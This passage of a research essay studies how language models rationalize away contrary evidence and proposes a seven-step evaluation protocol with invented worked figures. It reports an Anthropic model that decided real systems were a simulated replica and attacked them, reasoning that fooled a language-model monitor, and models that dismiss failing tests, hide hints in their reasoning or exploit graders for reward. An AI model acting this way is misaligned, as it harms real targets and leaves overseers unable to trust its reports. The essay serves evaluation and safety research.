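A third model, which Anthropic uses only internally, did test its theory. It found that a security certificate exactly matched the genuine one, but also that one reply had arrived implausibly fast. It called 31% of its evidence real, while fresh instances called 66% of it real, and it concluded that it was working in a "HERMETICALLY SEALED REPLICA" of the internet. Running checks is not enough if the model treats every conflicting result as a feature of the replica. The model later recognized a real company's name and stopped, but when Anthropic replayed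 that moment, it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays.

This model always admitted at least some bias when asked about its reasoning afterwards. These admissions are weak evidence, because the question included the claim that the model had explained away signs of a real system, and models often agree with such criticism whether or not it is correct.

Anthropic reported in July that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation, writing that it should not have based such strong claims about the model's beliefs on the model's own statements. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text gave some hints of unspoken doubt. In 44 of the 234 steps in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the tools' output described something real. But these tools can produce false descriptions,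 and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

The explanation also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which is itself a language model. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about half of them when it could not.

Anthropic found no single cause. It suggests that models may too readily assume they are in a simulation because so many of their training environments are simulations. The assumption is therefore often right in training, but it is wrong when the connection to the internet is real. More recent models did better on twelve scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, Claude Opus 5 about 1.7 and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 1.6.

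### When the tests really are at fault

When a test fails, a coding agent can assume that the test is to blame, and sometimes it is. *The Test Suite Was the Incident* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an app whose tests coding agents wrote in separate sessions. Each agent needed a user account to test with, and the quickest solution was to take an existing one, e2etester, and add whatever the new test required. Eventually five sets of tests each assumed something different about the account, and no agent had ever looked at all the tests together.

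The resulting failure happened every time, so it was not flaky. An agent that called it flaky would have been right to defend its code but wrong about the cause, and rerunning the test would have produced the same failure, which is evidence against the agent's explanation. A better check would be to give the failing test its own new account. If the test then passes with the same code, the shared account was the problem.

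Agents do not always test a diagnosis before acting on it, even when asked. In *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (2026), Meiklejohn reports asking Claude to begin each repair by writing a test that fails because of the bug. Claude instead reads the bug report, forms a theory of the cause and starts editing the code. Writing the test first would have required Claude to predict from its theory how the code would fail, and a wrong prediction could have revealed a wrong diagnosis before the repair.

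One clear case shows that a kind of response occurs, but not how common it is. Karpathy's exchange spread because it was funny, and Anthropic studied its incidents because the models had attacked real systems, but nobody collects the ordinary conversations in which a model sees the date on a calendar and accepts it.

Anthropic's training records allow a rough estimate of how often this happens. A language model searched them for episodes in which a model recognized a constraint, argued its way around it and acted against it. The search flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes, depending on the stage of training. Of the flagged episodes, 10.5% involved explaining away a failure, for example by dismissing a failed test as flaky and unrelated to the task, and 0.5% involved saying that the situation was not real. Explaining away failures therefore appeared in roughly two to four of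 every thousand episodes. The share would be higher among episodes in which something failed, and the search would have missed any excuse that did not lead the model to break a constraint.

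## How an evaluation could tell updating from rationalization

Most tests of self-correction count how often a model changes its answer, and the worse model can score higher on that measure. Suppose two models each answer 200 questions, 100 of them correctly. An evaluator then shows them sound evidence against every wrong answer and faulty evidence against every right one. The figures below are invented, and in them a model that revises a wrong answer always finds the right one.

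| | Wrong answers revised | Right answers dropped | Answers changed | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 115 | 105 of 200 |
| Model B | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 70 | 150 of 200 |

Models A and B revise wrong answers equally often. A changes more answers overall because it drops right answers almost as readily as wrong ones, so its extra changes don't show that it is more open to evidence. When A changes an answer, the odds that the old answer was wrong are only 60 to 55, compared with 60 to 10 for B.

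Wilie and colleagues guard against this by averaging a model's accuracy on problems where the conclusion should change with its accuracy on problems where it should stay the same. On that measure, A would get 52.5% and B 75%. A model that never changes a correct first conclusion gets 50%, and the best of the roughly thirty models they tested scored only about 50%.

Even the average does not show why B kept 40 wrong answers. B may have examined the evidence and found it weak, or perhaps it would have kept those answers whatever the evidence showed.

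### Why the explanation is not enough

B's stated reasons for keeping those answers may not show an evaluator why it kept them, because a model's written reasoning often leaves out what determined its answer. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to a question, finding the cases where the hint changes the answer, and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that suggestions from a supposed authority, or a pattern in the position of the correct options, swayed models that never mentioned them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was typically longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so an evaluator can't treat detail as a sign of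 honesty.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose rates of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for "consistency" hints, which present an answer as one the model has already given and so come closest to testing how it defends an earlier answer. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are all that many users see.

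A model can fail to mention one influence and still have weighed the others properly, so an omission alone doesn't show rationalization. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) therefore run each question with and without a hint. They call the reasoning motivated if the model gives the hinted answer only when it sees the hint. If it gives that answer both times, the hint made no difference.

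They then tried to tell the two cases apart from the hinted run alone, using only runs whose reasoning did not mention the hint. GPT-5-nano read the reasoning, while a small classifier called a probe used the model's internal activity. A probe applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, and one applied before the model had written any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano. This suggests that the model's state after reading the question already carries some information about whether it will follow the hint. The three models and the monitor were all small, so a stronger monitor might do better. The probe also still needs the paired runs, which supply its training labels.

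A model can also decide early without rationalizing. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses "post-hoc" for answers that a model settles on before it starts to reason in writing. A model may recognize at once that 391 is not prime and write out the factors afterwards. Its answer would be post-hoc in this sense but could still depend on the evidence. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) plants errors in the written reasoning and checks whether the conclusion changes with them, which tests whether the answer depends on that reasoning. To test for rationalization, an evaluator has to vary the evidence and see whether the answer depends on it.

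### A protocol in seven steps

Zhang and Li proved that no single run can establish whether an answer depends on the evidence, so the protocol proposed here compares several runs. It combines existing parts, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Cross right and wrong first answers with sound and faulty counterevidence.
2. Before showing any evidence, ask what would change the answer.
3. Show the evidence and record the type of response.
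4. If the model offers a rescue, ask what else the new auxiliary hypothesis implies.
5. Test that implication and see whether the model abides by the result.
6. In separate runs, present equally strong evidence in favour of the answer and compare the scrutiny.
7. Show the same evidence to a fresh instance, a new conversation with the same model, that never gave the answer.

### Setting up the conflict

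Step 1 detects both stubbornness and caving. The two invented models faced only two of the four possible combinations, and a model could do well on those two without using the evidence, by solving the question again from scratch whenever it is challenged. That would correct some wrong answers and confirm most right ones. The other two combinations expose this strategy. The table uses the rounding function from earlier, which the specification requires to turn 2.50 into 3. "Sound" evidence is evidence that deserves trust, even if it occasionally misleads.

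| First answer | Sound counterevidence | Faulty counterevidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong: the function returns 2 | A test expects 3, as the specification requires. The model should revise. | A test expects 4. The model should reject the test, and ideally notice that 2 is wrong too. |
| Right: the function returns 3 | A usually reliable accountant reports, mistakenly, that the rule has changed. The model should become less sure and ask for the new rule. | A test expects 2. The model should keep the function and explain what is wrong with the test. |

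Ma et al. and Wilie et al. tested versions of the top-left and bottom-right cells. Testing the other two requires scoring the model's confidence as well as its answer, because the accountant's report should weaken the model's claim without necessarily overturning it.

A model could still pass by recognizing carelessly written evidence as planted. Question difficulty is another confounder, because models get hard questions wrong more often and probably hold those answers less firmly. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) points out that earlier studies of conflicts between memory and evidence estimated how strongly a model held a belief instead of controlling it. An evaluator could control it by training the model on invented facts and varying how many times the model sees each one.

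Step 1 also needs evidence that looks relevant but settles nothing. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) asked 12 models questions whose answers nobody could know in advance, so the right response was to decline. The models committed to an answer 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, 54.0% when they also saw a full panel of data on the subject, and 3.5% when the panel was about something else. The models therefore distinguished relevant data from irrelevant data, but often answered even though the relevant data could not settle the question. Claude Opus 4.8 committed 86.1% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did, a difference large enough to distort any comparison of how readily models respond to evidence.

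Step 2 detects standards that shift after the result is known. If the model agreed beforehand that the specification decides what the function should return, it cannot easily dismiss the specification later. The evaluator should also record how confident the model is in its answer and in the test, so that the model cannot lower its estimate of the test's reliability after the test fails.

A model asked what would change its mind could pass by naming a condition that nothing will ever meet, such as a formal proof from three independent experts. The evaluator can counter this by asking which results would count as evidence and how much each would change the model's confidence. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi partly do this by setting the probabilities at which an agent may call a hypothesis supported or refuted. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) describes agents that give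 each explanation a next step and a predicted result, worded so that a different result refutes the explanation.

The wording of the question matters because models are poor at predicting their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' predictions about themselves are largely generic. On six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models also predicted rates up to 0.15 lower for themselves than for an unspecified AI agent. Their answers about the unspecified agent had much less of this flattering bias and predicted their own behaviour at least as accurately. It is therefore better to ask "What result should make someone give up this answer?" than "Would you change your mind?" Some runs should leave the question out, since stating a standard may make a model stick to it.

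### Following up a rescue

Step 3 uses the earlier classification of responses to detect silent retention, which a count of changed answers cannot distinguish from a well-argued refusal. Ríos-García and colleagues have tried something similar on a large scale. They required a quotation from the trace for every label, with one partial exception. The labeller could infer from an agent's actions that it had committed to an answer and was refusing to revise it, even if the agent never said so. An evaluator can avoid that inference by recording only whether the model submitted the same answer again.

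This step is the easiest to pass through wording alone, because a model could mention every conflict, write that it has considered them, and carry on as before. An annotator should therefore label the final answer and the reasoning separately, without knowing whether the answer was right.

Step 4 detects ad hoc rescues. Suppose the model says that the failed test is flaky. The evaluator asks it to predict an observation that would follow from this, and to say how probable that observation is if the test is flaky and if it isn't. The model might reply that the probability of at least one pass in twenty reruns is 0.9 if the test is flaky and 0.02 if it isn't. If the two probabilities are equal, the observation can't test the explanation, even if the prediction is precise.

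Asking for both probabilities also exposes predictions that don't test the explanation, as in Votsis's Zeus example, where objects fall at the same rate whether or not Zeus exists. A model could still choose a prediction that it already knows to be true. In *ULTRADISCOVERY*, a separate model call checks whether the data already show the predicted result and which explanations the result would distinguish. If the proposed step wouldn't distinguish any, the call suggests a better one. Eulig's check under changed conditions is similar, but someone other than the agent derives the prediction.

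In step 5 the evaluator runs the test. Suppose the model gave flakiness a probability of 0.5 and all twenty reruns fail. The odds of flakiness, calculated from the model's own figures, should fall from 1 to 0.1/0.98, a probability of about 0.09. If the model still gives 0.5, it has not accepted the test's result. If it accepts 0.09, its confidence in the function should also fall, unless it has another well-supported explanation for the failure. This step detects rescues that a model proposes but does not treat as open to refutation.

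A model could pass by conceding the point and immediately producing another excuse, so the evaluator has to follow the core claim through the whole exchange. The evaluator also has to count the excuses, because the probability that several independent excuses are all true is the product of their individual probabilities. The evaluation should include cases in which the test really is flaky. Otherwise a model that withdraws every excuse when asked about it would look exemplary.

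A model can also protect a wrong answer through its choice of tests. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) separates bias in interpreting evidence from bias in choosing which evidence to collect. It builds on a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people try to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 by proposing other triples. They tend to propose only triples that fit their guess, and a model that reruns one favourable case makes the same mistake. The evaluator should therefore run one test that the model chose and one that it did not. Takahara and Mizoguchi's agents chose everything they were tested on, so some of their hypotheses may have had easy tests.

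### Changing sides and changing authors

Step 6 comes from research on people, including the death penalty experiment. The evaluator writes two reports with the same method, length and source, except that the function passes in one and fails in the other. If the model looks for flaws only in the report where the function fails, its objections depend on the result rather than the method.

A model can have good reason to check a failed test more carefully than a passed one, so equal scrutiny is not always the right standard. Suppose a test gives the right verdict 90% of the time and the model is 90% sure that its function is correct. If the function fails, there is a 50% chance that the test is wrong. If it passes, the chance is only about 1%, so a model with limited time should check the failure first. When the model is only 50% sure of its function, the test has a 10% chance of being wrong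 whether the function passes or fails. The fairest comparison therefore uses answers the model was unsure of, because a large difference in scrutiny is hard to justify there.

A model could pass this step by listing the same objections to both reports and then discounting only the one that contradicts its answer. The evaluator should therefore compare changes in confidence as well as the number of objections and checks. The closest existing test is by Sadhu and colleagues, who found a statistically significant gap between supporting and opposing updates in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. But the models they tested gave one-word answers, so the study could not compare how the models scrutinized the evidence.

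Step 7 detects whether a model favors an answer because the answer is its own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write repairs for real software and then rate whether the repairs were correct. They measured how often a working repair got a higher rating than a failing one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.99 when the model saw its repair in a user's message in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated the repair in the turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the repair in the same reply. The score fell mainly because the model gave failing repairs higher ratings than it did in a new conversation, and allowing more reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias.

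Telling a model that it had written something was not enough to produce the bias. The bias was also much weaker, or absent, when another model or a person had written the material. An evaluator who inserts a ready-made wrong answer into a conversation would therefore underestimate the problem, so step 7 has to use answers that the model really gave. These findings agree reasonably well with those of Kumaran and colleagues, whose model stopped favouring its first answer when they attributed it to another model. Telling a model who wrote an answer can apparently remove the bias more easily than create it.

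Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, extended the comparison to moral dilemmas. They attributed the same planted opinion to the model's own earlier answer, the user or another AI, and found that models gave it the most weight when it was presented as their own. Since moral dilemmas have no agreed answer, the experiment can show that authorship affected the models' judgements but not that it made them worse.

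The fresh instance should receive everything the first one had, including its instructions and any earlier results. Otherwise the two may differ for good reasons, as they did when Anthropic showed Claude Mythos 5's tool results to instances that had not been told to expect a simulation. Even a fair comparison can miss errors that both instances share. Both come from the same training, so if the model is overconfident about its knowledge of biology, the fresh instance will dismiss the same data. The model can then pass step 7 while being equally wrong in both conversations, and only the known answers from step 1 can reveal the error.

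### Do updates follow from the prior?

One further measure needs no answer key. In the reviewer example from the section on probability, a bug report lowers the model's confidence in its function from 0.9 to 0.53. Such a report has a 17% chance of arriving, and if none arrives, the confidence rises to 0.976. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is

0.17 × 0.53 + 0.83 × 0.976 ≈ 0.90

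If a model updates as a Bayesian would, its expected confidence after seeing new evidence equals its starting confidence. A Bayesian can expect to change its mind, but not in a particular direction, because it would then already have reason to move that way. Mathematicians call this the martingale property.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned it into a test. For each question they record a model's confidence at the start of its reasoning, b_prior, and its later confidence, b_posterior. They then fit a straight line across many questions:

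b_posterior − b_prior = β₀ + β₁ · b_prior + ε

Here β₀ is a constant, ε is the part of the change that the line does not explain, and the *Martingale Score* is the estimate of β₁. Suppose a model moves on average from 0.8 to 0.86 when it starts out favouring a claim, and from 0.2 to 0.14 when it starts out against it. The change is 0.06 in the first case and −0.06 in the second, a difference of 0.12 across priors that differ by 0.6, so the score is 0.2. The model ends up more confident in its initial view, which He et al. call *belief entrenchment*. A score of 0 means that the prior does not predict the change, and a negative score means that the model tends to move back towards the middle.

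The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on forecasting questions, on opinions from a forum where people invite others to change their minds, and on decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. When the models reasoned on their own, 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. These figures are per step of reasoning, so the effect can build up over a long argument. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, 12 of 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from 0.

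Instructions had little effect on the average score, which was 0.072 when the models were asked to think critically, 0.075 without special instructions and 0.082 when they were told to keep their initial view. These differences are smaller than the margins of error.

He and colleagues also compared the Martingale Score with accuracy, using the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. On the forecasting questions, combinations of models and instructions with more predictable updates had worse Brier scores. Those with a Martingale Score near 0 had Brier scores slightly below 0.25, while those near 0.04 had Brier scores above it. The link did not appear for decisions about papers, perhaps because acceptance is a noisy standard of quality. The correlation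 also does not show that entrenchment caused the errors, since a weak forecaster may have both faults.

The Martingale Score's most serious limitation for detecting rationalization is that a model that never changes its confidence gets a perfect score of 0, because its updates are all zero and the prior cannot predict them. The score detects a model that reasons its way to greater certainty but misses one that ignores the evidence. All three negative scores for models reasoning alone occurred on the paper decisions, under instructions to hold on to the initial view. This is unlikely to mean that the instructions made the models more open-minded.

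A positive score is ambiguous too. A model may start with a cautious 0.6, work through the problem and end at a justified 0.95. If it does this regularly, its updates are predictable because its first estimates are too cautious. Checking the accuracy of both estimates would distinguish this from entrenchment.

Measuring confidence adds further uncertainty. He and colleagues had GPT-4o infer it from the model's text. GPT-4o's estimates correlated with those of two people at 0.88 and 0.72, where 1 is perfect, but each person rated only about twenty problems. Random errors in the first estimate lower the score, because an estimate that is too high by chance is usually followed by a lower one. The experiment studied only how models respond to their own reasoning, and He and colleagues leave new external evidence for later work.

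To use the score with external evidence, the evaluator would have to calculate it on questions separate from those in step 1, with evidence chosen without regard to the model's answer. In step 1 the evaluator always presents evidence against the model's answer, so even a perfect Bayesian that took the evidence at face value would keep moving away from its prior and get a negative score.

When the correct update is known, an evaluation can measure updating more directly. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares the changes in a model's beliefs with the changes that Bayes' rule requires. A slope of 1 means that the model's beliefs change by the right amount on average, and a slope below 1 means that they change too little. A model whose beliefs never change gets 0. In repeated games, Llama 3.1 70B started close to 1 and later fell below it.

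### Who should do the scoring

A program can score much of the protocol, including whether the answer changed, whether the twenty reruns passed and whether the model's new probability follows from its earlier ones. Someone still has to judge which type of response the model gave and whether its stated reason is specific, and scorers disagree on these judgments. Young reports that three automated methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave acknowledgement rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints about what the user believed, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance.

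Capable judges can do better on a well-defined question. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to rate how motivated a model's reasoning was. On 50 examples, its agreement with one of the researchers was 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A smaller judge was much less reliable. It sometimes correctly marked an answer as breaking the rules when it read only the answer, but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. An evaluator can check for this by getting a verdict both with and without the model's explanation. An explanation that makes the verdict more favorable without adding anything checkable has only persuaded the judge.

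Judges can also show the bias they are supposed to detect. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes judges that could inspect a database themselves to see whether an agent had moved its contents correctly. Two judges confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but one of them, which had also read a false note from a supposed expert, failed the agent. Judges should therefore not see earlier verdicts. Zhang and Li found that an answer key can mislead judges in the same way.

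Human scorers are necessary but imperfect. The philosophically trained raters in Drucker and Mahowald's experiment often disagreed about whether a counterexample was valid, and it may be just as hard to agree on whether an excuse is reasonable. Narrower questions would help, such as whether the model named a particular fault and whether anything in the record supports it. Scorers should also grade some excuses known to be true, to show whether they penalize every refusal to revise.

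### Training on the scores

Developers who can measure updating will want to train models to do it better. Whether that training would teach models to update better or only to rationalize more convincingly probably depends on which behavior they reward.

Rewarding the explanation is the riskiest choice. A model that gets credit for naming a specific fault, citing support and proposing a test can learn to write all three without using any of them to make its decision. Existing results make this a realistic worry. Howe and Carroll found that when training rewarded behaviour that later instructions forbade, models increasingly produced plausible justifications for ignoring the instructions. Young cites a finding by Yanda Chen and colleagues that models that learned during training to exploit hints for reward mentioned the hints in less than 2% of cases.

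Rewarding only the final answer avoids that incentive but may not teach a model much about using evidence. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) examined agents that must gather information before answering. Their rewards rose during training, but they became only slightly better at tracking what the information implied and no better at choosing what to find out. One weakness can hide the other, because an informative question brings little reward if the agent then misuses the reply.

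*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) uses simulated tasks in which a program can calculate exactly what an agent should believe given the evidence so far. The reward does not depend on what the agent writes about its beliefs. In one example, an agent that answers too early loses 7.42 points, while one that takes an unnecessary extra step loses very little. A variant also scores the stated belief with a *proper scoring rule*, under which a forecaster expects the best score by stating the probability it actually holds. This method suits step 5, where the correct update follows from known figures, but few real tasks have such a program.

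Training on cases with known correct responses can at least change a model's behaviour. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* reports that training on 540 cases removed the tendency to answer unanswerable questions in four subject areas, though a version trained on 516 cases still failed. The cases have to include both mistaken objections and valid corrections, since Ma and colleagues showed that training a model to resist pressure can make it worse at accepting corrections.

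Another option is to reward honesty separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that follows its answer with a report on whether it obeyed its instructions. The report is rewarded only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction without admitting it in 4.4% of cases on average. When OpenAI deliberately trained the model with a weak grader, the model learned to exploit the grader and its answers became less accurate, but its reports became more accurate.

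An evaluator could ask the model for a similar report on whether it had checked its excuse and what it would have concluded from the opposite result. But OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as when the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. A model that doesn't detect its own rationalization would not confess to it. The experiment was also small and concerned violations of instructions, not explanations of contrary evidence.

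He et al. suggest using the Martingale Score as a training objective. Used alone, it would reward a model for never changing its confidence. Adding the Brier score of the final forecast to the objective would remove most of the advantage of never updating, since a model that ignores good evidence forecasts badly. The model could still lower its Martingale Score by adjusting the confidence it reports at the start, so the objective should also include the Brier score of the first forecast.

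Steps 3 and 4, which depend on wording, are therefore poor sources of reward, but a program can check the outcomes of steps 1 and 5. Developers could train on those two and keep steps 6 and 7 for testing, with new subjects and new kinds of evidence. If training had improved updating, the model should also treat favourable and unfavourable reports more evenly and judge its own answers more as a fresh instance does. If its explanations became more convincing to judges but those two comparisons stayed the same, the training would have taught it to explain away evidence more persuasively.
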